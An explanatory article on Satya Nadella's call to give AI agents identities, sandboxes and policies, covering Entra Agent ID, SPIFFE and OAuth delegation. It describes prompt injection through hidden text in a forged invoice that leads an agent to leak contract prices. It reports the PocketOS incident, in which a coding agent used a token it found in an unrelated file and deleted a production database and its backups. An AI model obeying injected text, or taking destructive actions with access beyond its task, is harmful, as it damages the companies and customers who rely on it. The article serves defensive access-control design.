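# Satya Nadella's proposal that AI agents get identities like human employees

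## What Nadella said in June 2026

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that companies that use AI agents need to give them identities, sandboxes and policies. Journalists reported this as a proposal to treat AI agents like human employees, and the remark circulated mostly in that form. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with limited human direction. An identity here is the agent's own entry in a company's computer systems and does not imply personhood. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach, and a policy is a rule about what it may do.

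### What an agent does

Whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a search function, and outputs a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches a limit. Microsoft's *The agentic future* describes agents as "specialized AI tools built to handle specific processes". Nadella gave a fuller account on 2 June 2026, in the keynote that opened Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. According to the transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), he said that agents write and run code as they go and act on files, on devices and across the network, and that this "creates new risk".

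The risk comes from the model choosing the steps, which means nobody can list in advance everything an agent will access. An author can write that list for an ordinary script because the script performs the same operations in the same order every night.

Suppose a company's finance manager approves about 400 supplier invoices a month and hands the checking to an agent. When an invoice arrives in the shared mailbox, the agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and compares them with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier list. If everything matches, it queues a payment for the manager to approve. If something doesn't match, it sends her a note or drafts an email asking the supplier for a correction. The agent needs to read the mailbox, the purchasing system and the supplier list, and to write to the payment queue. It doesn't need access to the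 payroll, and it should not be able to change a supplier's bank details, because a forged invoice with a new account number is a well-known way to steal from a company.

### How an employee gets and loses access

A human clerk in the same job would get access through a routine that most large companies follow in some form. Once the personnel department records the hire, the IT department creates an account for her in the company's directory, the central list of the people, programs and machines that may use its systems. The entry has a unique name and usually records her job, department and manager. She receives a password and a second way to prove her identity, such as a code on her phone. An administrator then adds the account to a group, such as "accounts payable", whose permissions let her open invoices and prepare payments.

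If she later moves to the purchasing department, the administrator should remove her old permissions as well as add the new ones. Companies often neglect to remove old permissions, so people who have worked in several departments can end up with a lot of access they no longer need. Here the leftover access would be dangerous, because someone who can both place an order and prepare the payment for it can pay a supplier who does not exist. On the day she leaves the company, the IT department disables her account and ends any session still open on her devices. It often keeps the disabled account for some time so that older records of her actions can still be traced to a named person.

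Authentication means proving who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what the requester may do. The clerk authenticates herself when she signs in with her password and code. If she then tries to open the payroll, the payroll system refuses because she isn't authorized to do so. Either check can fail while the other works. A thief with her password and phone gets past authentication and can do whatever she could do, while a clerk with too many permissions can cause a serious loss under her own name.

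The same checks apply to the invoice agent. The purchasing system has to verify that a request comes from this agent, not the finance manager or another program, and check whether the agent is allowed to see the order.

Microsoft sells software for this work. Entra manages identities and access, and Purview labels and protects data. Agent 365 relies on both to register, monitor and govern a company's AI agents.

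### The podcast

Nadella made his remark on *Possible*, a podcast hosted by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, in an episode posted on 5 June 2026. Microsoft's Build conference had opened three days earlier, and Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* that Nadella proclaimed a "new paradigm" in the opening keynote. Hoffman had sat on Microsoft's board for ten years and announced during the podcast conversation that he was leaving it.

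The control of agents was one of many subjects Nadella discussed. Possible (2026) describes an episode about work, business and society in which he argued that human capital and "token capital" have become intertwined. Peregian Digital Hub's *AI is the future of the firm, not a technology play* (2026) describes token capital as the proprietary knowledge, tacit experience and trained models that a firm accumulates. A company that builds this capital by letting agents work in its operations has to give them access to its systems and decide the terms of that access.

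"You need to give them identities, you need to give them sandboxes," Nadella told Hoffman about AI agents, and companies then need to "set policies to govern them" (Business Insider, *Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Treated Like Human Employees*, 2026). It makes practical sense to put policies last, because a rule that an invoice agent may not change bank details, for example, has no effect unless the company's systems can tell that agent from everything else that sends them requests.

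*Microsoft Has 20 Million Copilot Seats. The Agents Inside Them Are Ungoverned*, by the consultant adilghazali (2026), quotes two more sentences from the episode. Nadella said that agents need to be "fully inspectable and fully auditable", and that once an agent can write and execute code, the code has to run in an environment governed by policy. The second requirement matters because an agent that can write and run code is no longer confined to the tools on its list. If the invoice agent cannot open a supplier's file, it may write a small program to convert the file, and that program can reach whatever its environment allows.

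Microsoft had staged a demonstration of this at Build. Two presenters switched off the built-in safeguards of OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Windows computer, and told it to delete every file on the desktop. Windows gave the agent read-only access to that folder. The agent tried several times, but *Microsoft Build 2026* records that 94 image files remained. A vendor's rehearsed demonstration is weak evidence of how well the product resists a determined attack, but it does show that a sandbox is meant to protect files even when an agent has been told to delete them and keeps trying.

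Nadella often runs 100 AI coding agents at once and finds it hard to guide each of them through a chat interface, Business Insider reported. "The cognitive load on me managing this is so high," he told Hoffman. He had made nearly the same complaint at Build when introducing Microsoft's new GitHub Copilot app, telling developers that anyone with a hundred command-line sessions open needs something new. The anecdote was therefore partly a sales argument, but the difficulty is real. If each of 100 agents needs an answer every ten minutes, the person in charge gets a question every six seconds, which is too fast to check work properly. Much of what keeps the agents within bounds has to work without a person watching.

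That helps to explain why Nadella expected people's confidence in agents to rest on "security, containment, managability, and observability". He does not define these terms in the quotations, but all four are common in computing and are easy to apply to the invoice agent. Security would mean that an outsider cannot take control of it, for example by hiding instructions in the text of a forged invoice. If an outsider did succeed, containment would limit the damage to the payment queue. Manageability would mean that the finance manager or the IT department can change the agent's permissions or switch it off, and observability that they can see what it did with each of the 400 invoices.

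All four concern control over the agent rather than the quality of its work. An agent could satisfy all four and still approve an invoice for twice the agreed price. At Build, Microsoft presented separate tools for scoring how well an agent performs its task.

### What the headlines added

None of the sentences that Business Insider quoted from Nadella mentions employees. The reporters made the comparison themselves, writing that Microsoft is "starting to think of them like human employees", and the headline attributed it to Nadella. A version of the same article, *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees*, has a photo caption in which he "says that AI agents should be treated just like human employees". The summary line above the text is more cautious, saying that part of the answer "might involve treating them like people".

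Other outlets worked from that report and moved further from the quotation. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"* added the word "deserve" in its headline, and its caption said he wanted agents "to be treated like your staff". Windows Report's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Managed Like Employees* credited Windows Central and presented the comparison as Nadella's belief. The aggregator Feedbagel, in *Satya Nadella*, copied Business Insider's photo caption and listed it among the "key quotes". telecomlive.in's *As companies figure out the best way to manage AI agents* described his secret as giving agents "the exact same guardrails as human workers".

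Two of these additions change the meaning. "Deserve" implies that agents are owed a directory entry, but Nadella said "need" and was instructing companies about their own needs. The phrase about identical guardrails conflicts with his list, which includes sandboxes, a control that companies don't apply to human employees.

The published quotations don't show whether Nadella made the comparison himself elsewhere in the episode. Peregian Digital Hub quotes him asking what work will look like with "20,000 employees and 20 million agents, all in a loop", or a thousand agents for each employee. He counted them as separate groups that work together, and the ratio suggests that he did not have ordinary staffing in mind. In the Build keynote he said that agents require their own identities and access controls "even when they're working on your behalf". A colleague who followed him on stage said that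 companies must manage every agent with "the same rigor as users, apps, and devices". That comparison is broader than the one in the headlines because it likens agents to software and devices as well as to people.

Some of Nadella's remarks did encourage the reporters' interpretation. In the same keynote he introduced what Microsoft calls autopilots, long-running agents that "can have a name, personality, custom connectors, context, and memory". The first, Scout, joins group chats and handles email threads, and Nadella promised a "complete digital team" of others. In November 2025, GeekWire quoted him as saying that Microsoft's per-user business is "not just per user, it's per agent", which was a remark about what the company can charge for. The GeekWire reporter, not Nadella, compared Microsoft's new tools for managing agents to the way a personnel department oversees staff. Nadella has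 said elsewhere that the industry will build identity management and security for agents, as it did for people.

The June remark is best read narrowly, as a proposal that companies extend to agents the kind of access control they already apply to people, and add containment that people do not need. Microsoft was promoting the idea well before the podcast. In May 2025 it announced a preview of Entra Agent ID, which automatically gives each agent that developers create in two of its products a unique identity in a company's Entra directory (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft said the purpose was to prevent "agent sprawl", a build-up of agents that leaves a company with blind spots.

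## What it means for an agent to have an identity

An agent identity is the agent's own entry in a company's directory. It lets the company's systems recognise the agent, grant it access and record what it did. If the invoice agent's company used Entra, the entry would have a permanent identifier, generated by Microsoft's software, and a display name, such as "Invoice checker", that an administrator could change. Access decisions should therefore depend on the identifier.

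People can confuse an agent's identity with its persona, which is the name, face and manner it presents to them. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that companies will have to manage agents' identities as "discrete personas". Renaming the invoice agent "Ivy" and giving it a cartoon portrait would not change which files it can open. A chatbot with a name and a cheerful tone that runs on a borrowed password has a persona but no identity of its own.

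In philosophy, identity often means whatever makes something the same thing over time. A directory entry does not establish that an agent is still the same agent, because the IT department can rewrite the agent's instructions and give it new tools without changing the entry. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, defines identity more broadly than Microsoft does, as the continuing match between what a company declares an agent to be and what the agent is observed to do. By that definition, the invoice agent's identity would be faulty if it began approving forged invoices, even if its Entra entry were still correct.

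A directory entry also does not give an agent legal or moral status. Company directories list laptops too, and laptops have no rights. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal personhood and that its authority comes from a person or an organisation.

### Three ways to log in

An agent without its own entry has to log in as someone or something else. Suppose the invoice agent queues a suspicious payment at 02:14, and the IT department wants to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again.

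| How the agent logs in | What the payment system's log records | What the IT department can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| With the finance manager's password | The finance manager queued the payment | Her account, which also locks her out |
| With a service account that also runs the nightly reports | "finance-automation" queued the payment | The shared account, which also stops the reports |
| With its own identity | The invoice agent queued the payment | The agent alone |

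An agent that signs in with the manager's password not only confuses the log but can also approve the payments it queues, which the company wanted the manager to do. This kind of sign-in also tends to break because, as Microsoft warns, checks such as a second sign-in factor or an approved device are designed for human users and fail for agents. An agent can properly act on a person's behalf if the record lists both, but that requires the agent to have its own identity.

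A service account, the older kind of entry for software, suits a script whose steps never vary. If a company set up a service account for the invoice agent alone, the log and the off switch would work almost as well as with an agent identity. But the account wouldn't require a sponsor or have a label marking its user as an AI agent. Microsoft also blocks agent identities from some of the most powerful permissions in Entra, a restriction that doesn't apply to ordinary service accounts.

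According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent holders of an identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Agents that customers had built with Microsoft's own tools could also lack agent identities. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online log of changes to the product and its documentation, Microsoft began in September 2026 to automatically move older agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little code, to agent identities.

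Even when an agent has its own identity, administrators need to read the log with care. Microsoft describes a field in Entra's audit log that marks whether an agent was involved in an event. But its FAQ says that the audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, and that administrators have to look up the identifier to find out what it belongs to. A company that relies on this distinction should test it before it has an incident to investigate.

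### Microsoft's design

Microsoft previewed Entra Agent ID in 2025 and has since made it generally available. The design starts with a template that Microsoft calls a blueprint. A blueprint for invoice agents, for example, would record the kind of agent, its publisher and the permissions every such agent starts with. The blueprint is also a directory entry itself, and Microsoft allows it only to create and remove agent identities there.

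Suppose the company has finance departments in Leeds and Lyon. Each gets an invoice agent made from the same blueprint but with its own identity, and an administrator can give either agent extra permissions. Neither agent has a password or key. When the Leeds agent needs the purchasing system, the software that runs it presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and requests a token in the Leeds agent's name. A token is a signed, time-limited statement of who is making a request. The purchasing system checks the signature and then whether the Leeds agent may see the order.

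An administrator can disable the Leeds agent alone, or stop both agents from signing in by disabling the blueprint. But because the agents share one credential, anyone who steals it can affect every agent made from that blueprint. Microsoft therefore advises separate blueprints for agents that run in separate environments and don't share secrets.

Some systems accept only user accounts. An agent identity is a type of entry for programs, and Microsoft notes that such entries can't have a mailbox, take part in a Teams chat or appear in the organisational chart. A company that wants an agent to do these things can add a second entry, the agent's user account. Each agent can have at most one, and the link between the two entries is permanent. Microsoft gives the account no password and bars it from privileged administrator roles. The invoice agent reads a shared mailbox, so it might not need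 this account, but it would need one if suppliers were to write to it at its own address.

Microsoft calls an agent with such an account a "digital worker". Its example is an AI sales representative with a mailbox, a place in the company's address list and a human manager. Microsoft also advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, partly because they would appear in the address list among employees and be harder to tell apart. The digital worker's place in that list is in some tension with this advice, though a mark in the directory shows that its account belongs to an agent.

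Because an agent's account resembles a human user's, the agent can also get access by mistake. Many companies fill groups by rule, for example by adding every user whose department is "Finance". *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) warns that an agent's user account can match such a rule and inherit the group's access without the group's owner noticing. The invoice agent could then open the payroll if the finance group can. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a clarification that sign-in policies aimed at "all users" don't apply to agents' user accounts, so an administrator has to select agents separately. The agent could therefore get the finance staff's access without having to meet their sign-in conditions.

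### The sponsor, and how an identity ends

Every agent identity must have a sponsor when it is created, a person responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether it is still needed. Microsoft also accepts certain groups as sponsors, and allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent. An agent can also have an owner, who looks after its technical settings, and a manager, who shows where the agent sits in the organisation but cannot change or delete it. For the invoice agent, the finance manager would be the natural sponsor and someone in IT the owner.

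A sponsor can disable the agent or delete it, and others can reverse the deletion. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could also switch an agent back on, but a correction on 4 September 2026, reproduced in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), removed that power. A finance manager who disables the agent by mistake at the end of the month now has to find an owner or an administrator to switch it back on. This is sensible, since someone who understands invoices can tell that something is wrong but may not know whether the agent is safe to restart.

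The requirement guarantees little more than a name in the sponsor field. When someone creates an agent without choosing a sponsor, Entra usually lists that person as the sponsor, though they may only have been trying out an idea. Microsoft says that if a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. That manager may never have heard of the agent.

Expiry dates offer better protection against neglect. A company can grant the invoice agent access to the supplier list for, say, six months. Entra notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and if the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. Many companies are less strict about employees' leftover permissions. Microsoft is also testing a policy for unused agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90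 and deletes it after 455.

Disabling an identity leaves its entry in place, which suits an investigation. Deleting a blueprint also removes all the agents made from it, though Microsoft warns that this clean-up can happen hours or days later. Administrators then have 30 days to restore the entries. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the agents' user accounts. The page on deletion states that the clean-up removes them too, but the FAQ states that they remain in the directory, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them manually.

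### Proving which program is calling

Companies authenticate people by something they know, have or are, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Otsuka and colleagues argue that none of these works for an agent. It has no body, so it has no fingerprint. Anything it "knows" or "has" is data, which can be copied perfectly. Its behaviour doesn't reliably identify it either, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

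Ordinary server programs have no bodies either, and before AI agents became common, engineers had begun to identify these programs by examining them as they ran instead of relying on a secret stored with them. Otsuka and colleagues consider the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, or SPIFFE, the most mature standard of this kind. SPIFFE gives each piece of software a structured name, such as "finance/invoice-checker", and a signed document that proves its right to the name.

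SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, issues these documents. An administrator first registers the conditions for using a name. For example, a program might have to start from a certain folder, under a certain system account and on the finance department's servers, to use the name "finance/invoice-checker". A small helper program on each server then proves to SPIRE's central server which machine it is running on. It might send a document from the cloud provider, which the central server checks with the provider.

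When the invoice agent starts, it requests its identity from the helper without presenting a password. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then checks that process's properties against the registered conditions. If they match, the agent receives a certificate and a private key. The purchasing system can verify the certificate, and the agent shows that the certificate is its own by signing data with the key.

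A thief who copies the agent's files to a laptop gains nothing from this system, because the laptop fails the check on the machine. A stolen key would work only briefly, because SPIFFE replaces keys often and automatically. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, notes that an attacker cannot reuse a stolen key once it has expired. But the standard assumes that programs on the same machine cannot steal each other's keys, which the company must ensure.

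Entra can work similarly. A blueprint can rely on proof from another identity system, which Microsoft recommends for agents in regular use. It can also hold a client secret, which amounts to a password. If the company chooses a long-lived secret, short-lived tokens give little protection, because a thief with the secret can keep requesting new ones.

Neither system checks what the agent is about to do. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the "container" and not the "content", which includes the model and its instructions. If hidden text in a forged invoice causes the agent to queue a payment to a thief, the request still passes authentication because it comes from the right program on the right server with a fresh key.

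### Copies, replaced models and short-lived helpers

An employee has one entry in the company directory, but a single agent identity can cover many running copies of the same software. Suppose the company starts 100 copies of the invoice agent from one blueprint. If each copy serves a different subsidiary and needs a different supplier list, Microsoft's design gives each its own identity. If all 100 do the same work to clear a backlog, Microsoft advises running them under one identity, arguing that separate entries would add work without improving audit or access control. SPIFFE also allows one name to cover many running copies. Microsoft's list of best practices recommends a unique identity for each agent "instance", but Microsoft appears to mean different agents there, not copies of the same one.

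The advice is sound for ordinary programs, whose copies behave alike, but weaker for AI agents. Each copy reads different invoices, so hidden text in one invoice could take over copy 37 while the other 99 work normally. The work of all 100 would appear in the directory's log under the same identifier, and disabling that identifier would stop them all. To find copy 37, the company would need the agent's own software to record a session number with every action. Microsoft suggests this for busy systems that share an identity, but it works only if the developers remembered to include the session numbers.

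Replacing an agent's model raises the question of whether it is still the same agent. If the IT department switches the invoice agent to a newer model overnight, its identifier, permissions and sponsor stay the same, and its log continues without a break. If the company replaced a human clerk, the new clerk would get a new account.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model's identity from an agent's, which consists of its instructions, tools and credentials. They treat the running program and the authority passed to it as further kinds of identity. In the invoice example, the model has changed but most of the rest has not. Keeping the directory entry is reasonable because the agent has the same job and the same person is responsible for it. But the manager's confidence is based on months of work by the old model, and the entry gives her no reason to extend that confidence to the new one.

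One proposal in the survey would tie an agent's identity to its model by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters and software version, in the agent's identity document. Any change to the model would then make the identity invalid. This would detect a secret replacement, but it would also force the company to issue a new identity after every routine update. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot inspect the parameters, so it would have to trust the supplier. Recording the model's version with each action and repeating the tests after a change would be easier, but it would not stop an unapproved model from running.

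Short-lived agents are harder to accommodate. Suppose the agent starts a second agent to read the delivery note attached to each invoice and shuts it down ten seconds later. Microsoft presents agent identities as suited to this and notes that a company may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. The first agent can give its helper a temporary identity that inherits permissions from the blueprint, and delete that identity when the task ends. A stolen token would then be of little use once the helper was gone.

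The directory is slow for this purpose. Creating an entry takes an unpredictable amount of time, and Microsoft warns that requests made in quick succession sometimes fail because the system cannot yet find an entry that was just created. Some non-Microsoft platforms also have a limit of 250 identities per blueprint, and a deleted identity counts towards it for 30 days unless someone permanently removes it sooner. At 400 invoices a month and one helper per invoice, the company would reach the limit in about 19 days. The finance manager would also become the sponsor of hundreds of entries, none of which would last long enough for her to review.

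For such cases, Microsoft's design guide recommends a shared identity, with session numbers to tell the helpers apart. This is probably right when the helper needs the same access as the agent that started it, but a temporary identity is more useful when the helper needs less. For example, a helper that only reads delivery notes doesn't need to write to the payment queue, but it could do so under a shared identity.

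### What the standards still lack

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no standard that covers an agent's identity from creation to removal. They rate SPIFFE and related work on identities for programs as ready for use, but SPIFFE establishes only who is calling. OAuth, the common way for a person to let one program use another service on her behalf, handles a single handover of authority but has no standard way to follow a longer chain. They judge that SAML, an older method of signing in to many services at once, fails for agents because it was designed for a person using a browser. A draft standard meant to combine several methods for agents still had "TODO Security" in place of its discussion of security risks.

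They identify five gaps: checking what an agent intends, tracing responsibility when agents pass work to other agents, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, enforcing rules that are hard to inspect, and keeping such a system sustainable to run. They conclude that more engineering alone will not close these gaps and that identity systems for agents cannot be extensions of those for people. The failure of SAML supports the second conclusion. But the method they rate most highly grew out of identity systems for ordinary programs, so companies do not have to start from nothing.

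In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources, focusing on what happens after authentication. They want every important action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They think few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements. They argue that a system should decide whether to allow an action each time an agent tries to use a tool, because a valid identity does not show that a particular request belongs to the agent's task.

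The main gaps they find are in enforcing such decisions while the agent is running and in aggregation bounds, their term for limits on what a series of individually permitted actions can add up to. For example, the invoice agent may look up any supplier's bank details to check an invoice. If a system judges each request separately, the agent can look up every supplier in turn and assemble a complete list of account numbers, with a valid identity and permission for every step.

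## Whose authority an agent uses

The invoice agent can prove its identity to the purchasing system, but this does not establish what it may do there or on whose behalf. Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey research on this problem in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* and point out that an agent can have a tool without having permission for every use of it. An agent with an email tool can write to anyone, even if the finance manager only wants it to write to suppliers.

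A clerk's authority comes with her job, but an agent usually acts on authority that someone has delegated to it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, calls an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". In the invoice example, the agent's authority comes from the finance manager, who gets hers from the company.

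### Impersonation, delegation and standing authority

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways for a program to use someone else's authority, and an agent can use either to act for the manager. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the manager, so its log shows only her. This is still safer than giving the agent her password, because the company can limit what the agent may do in her name and for how long. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and each request identifies both the agent and the manager it represents.

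An agent can also have its own authority. For example, it might count a department's unpaid invoices every night without a request from any particular person. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) allows for this case by letting the program authenticate as itself and receive access that the company arranged beforehand.

Delegation suits the work the agent does for the manager, because the receiving system can check both parties' permissions. It can deny access to a folder if either the manager or the agent isn't allowed to open it.

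### A delegated request, step by step

Before OAuth, people often let a program use another service for them by giving the program their password. Hardt notes that the program had to store the password, got far more access than it needed, and could be shut out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that used it.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to check a batch of invoices from three suppliers against the contracts and delivery notes in the company's document store. The agent's software sends her browser to an authorization server, which issues tokens. She signs in there, so the agent never handles her password, and approves the access the agent has requested. The server returns a short code, which the agent's software sends back with proof of its own identity to get a token. The software then includes the token in each request to the document store.

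Hardt's standard does not specify what the token contains. Jones and colleagues add a way to record delegation. The agent's software submits one token for the manager and another for itself, and the server can issue a new token that identifies both.

| Part of the token | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server |
| Subject (the person represented) | The finance manager |
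| Actor (the program acting) | The invoice agent |
| Audience (the system that should accept it) | The document store |
| Scope (the access granted) | Read three folders |
| Expiry | 10:30 |

The document store checks that the token comes from an issuer it trusts, is meant for the document store, has not expired and has a scope that covers the requested folder. It should then check its own rules on whether the manager may open that folder, because her consent cannot give the agent access she lacks. If the agent presented the same token to the payroll system, that system should refuse it because the token is meant for the document store.

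At 10:31 the agent needs a new token. It may be able to get one without asking the manager, because OAuth also allows refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens with the same or narrower scope. A short expiry limits how long a stolen access token works, but a person doesn't necessarily review the agent's access every half hour.

The scope in the table is more precise than many real ones. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft published through the IETF, which maintains many internet standards, argues that OAuth scopes are too coarse for agents. It recommends permissions such as "can read file X in folder Y until time T", whereas an ordinary scope might open a whole document service.

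Engineers haven't settled how to name the agent in a token. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards offer the parts but no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a person. An earlier proposal, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have identified the agent when the person gave consent, but it expired in February 2026. By September, an IETF working group had adopted a broader draft, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026).

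### From 40 folders to three

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The finance manager can open 40 folders in the document store. The IT department has cleared the invoice agent for 12 of them, which hold contracts and delivery notes. The morning's batch involves three suppliers with one folder each, so the agent's token should cover only those three folders.

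The token should cover only the folders that the manager can open, the agent is cleared for and the task needs. If the company ignored what the task needs, the agent could read nine folders it had no use for. If it also ignored the agent's clearance, the agent could read all 40 folders the manager can open, including perhaps her notes on her staff's salaries. If the manager loses access to one of the three folders the token covers, the agent should lose it too.

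Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, calculate an agent's access as an intersection of this kind. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view an engineering folder only while Bob may view it, his delegation is in force and the agent has an active session in the engineering department. Their system checks these conditions at each request, whereas a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it. If the manager lost access to a folder at 10:05, her agent's token would still list that folder until 10:30, and the document store would have to check separately for the change.

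The IT department can look up M and A, but T is harder to determine because the agent chooses its own steps. Zhou and Zhang point out that the access a task needs depends on the plan. The invoice agent could compare the batch with three folders inside the company, or it could upload all 12 to an outside analysis service, a plan that may require access the task doesn't. They want the agent to look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) here means the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent has been granted. If no such plan exists, the agent should ask for more access or propose a more modest result. They also suggest authorizing a limited first look. The invoice agent might read only the folder names, work out which three it needs and then request a token for those.

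### What a helper may receive

The agent might call a second agent to read one supplier's delivery notes. The first agent can pass on access only to the three folders in its token for this task, even though it is cleared for 12 and the manager can open 40. The second agent needs just one of the three, so it should get a token that lets it read only that folder and expires no later than 10:30.

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, states the general rule that the authority used at each step must be a subset of the authority granted at the step before. The draft applies this to amounts as well as to access. If the agent may queue payments of up to €5,000, a helper that queues payments for it needs a limit of €5,000 or less. Giving the helper a token with no limit would break the rule, since it could then queue payments of any amount.

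The delegation standard from Jones and colleagues does not enforce this. A token can record that the manager delegated to the agent and the agent to the helper, but under the standard, receiving systems must ignore earlier actors when they decide on access. A well-configured authorization server would give the helper a narrower token, but the document store could not verify from that token that it was narrower than the agent's.

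Asor proposes putting a hash of the previous token in each new one. The helper presents the whole chain, and the document store checks every signature and confirms that access never widened along the way. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a related format that lists the tools an agent may use and the input values it may give them. Both proposals are drafts by individuals who work at companies in this field, and neither is a standard that the finance manager's company could expect its suppliers to support.

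Even when each delegation narrows an agent's permissions, the helpers together can exceed the total the manager intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. In the invoice example, two helpers with limits of €5,000 each could queue €10,000 between them. Asor's format doesn't restrict how many helpers an agent may call and leaves that to the system issuing the tokens. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each helper reserves part of the €5,000 before it queues a payment. The system has to check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two helpers could claim the same money.

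### The confused deputy

Suppose a thief sends a forged invoice with hidden text telling the reader to reply with two other suppliers' contract prices, "for reconciliation". The thief can't open the contracts, but the agent can, and it can also send email. If the model follows the instruction, the document store receives a valid token from the right agent for folders that agent is allowed to open. The mail system receives a message from a program that is allowed to send mail. The thief gets the prices even though every check worked as designed.

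Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate access and someone else gets it to use that access for their own purpose. A correct identity doesn't prevent this, because the identity doesn't show where the idea for the request came from.

Delegation prevents one version of the problem. If the agent worked under its own standing authority, a junior clerk could use it to get a contract she isn't allowed to open. A delegated token would identify the clerk as the subject, so the document store would deny the request. Delegation doesn't help with the forged invoice, because there the agent is acting for the manager, who is entitled to see the contracts.

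Narrow tokens limit what a deceived agent can leak. An agent with a token for three folders can leak only those three, while one impersonating the manager might leak 40. Asor correctly notes that an attacker cannot make a helper use authority that the agent above it lacked, but those three folders may still contain exactly what the attacker wants.

Zhou and Zhang propose distinguishing text that may inform a decision from text that may authorize one. An invoice agent can look up a supplier's address in the company's supplier list, but an invoice cannot add a new recipient, however relevant it looks to the task. They warn that such a restriction can be lost as it passes through a company's systems. A manager may have approved "send a correction request to the supplier on the order", but if the agent's credential records only permission to send mail, the mail service will correctly accept the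 credential and deliver the message to a thief. The mail service also needs to receive the restriction on recipients, or another program has to check each message before it is sent.

Some research systems try to enforce the distinction by tracking where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates task planning from the processing of untrusted data and checks the origin of values when the agent calls a tool. Such a system could block mail to an address that appeared only in an invoice, but only if someone had written that rule and the system had labelled the address's origin correctly.

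### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. No thief was involved. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single delete command. The volume belonged to the production system, and the command also deleted Railway's backups of it. The deletion took nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent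 deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Railway disputes this in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one workspace or one project and says that Crane's had the widest access available. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

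Both accounts can be largely right. Narrower tokens existed, but the workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not which actions it allows. A token confined to staging could not have deleted the production database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he needed a token that worked in production, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that could change domains there but not delete volumes.

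Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The model wrote this afterwards in reply to his question, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted that way. The delete command, which both Crane and Railway reproduce, is much better evidence of what happened. Railway later recovered the data.

### Would Nadella's recipe have prevented it?

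Six weeks later Nadella told companies to give agents identities and sandboxes and to set policies for them. A separate identity would have made little difference at PocketOS, because the agent sent a token that Crane had made for another purpose, and Railway treated the request like one from any other program holding that token. An identity helps only if the receiving system checks that the token belongs to the caller. Asor's draft requires the caller to prove this by showing that it holds a secret key matching the token. Even then, PocketOS would have had to keep the key somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

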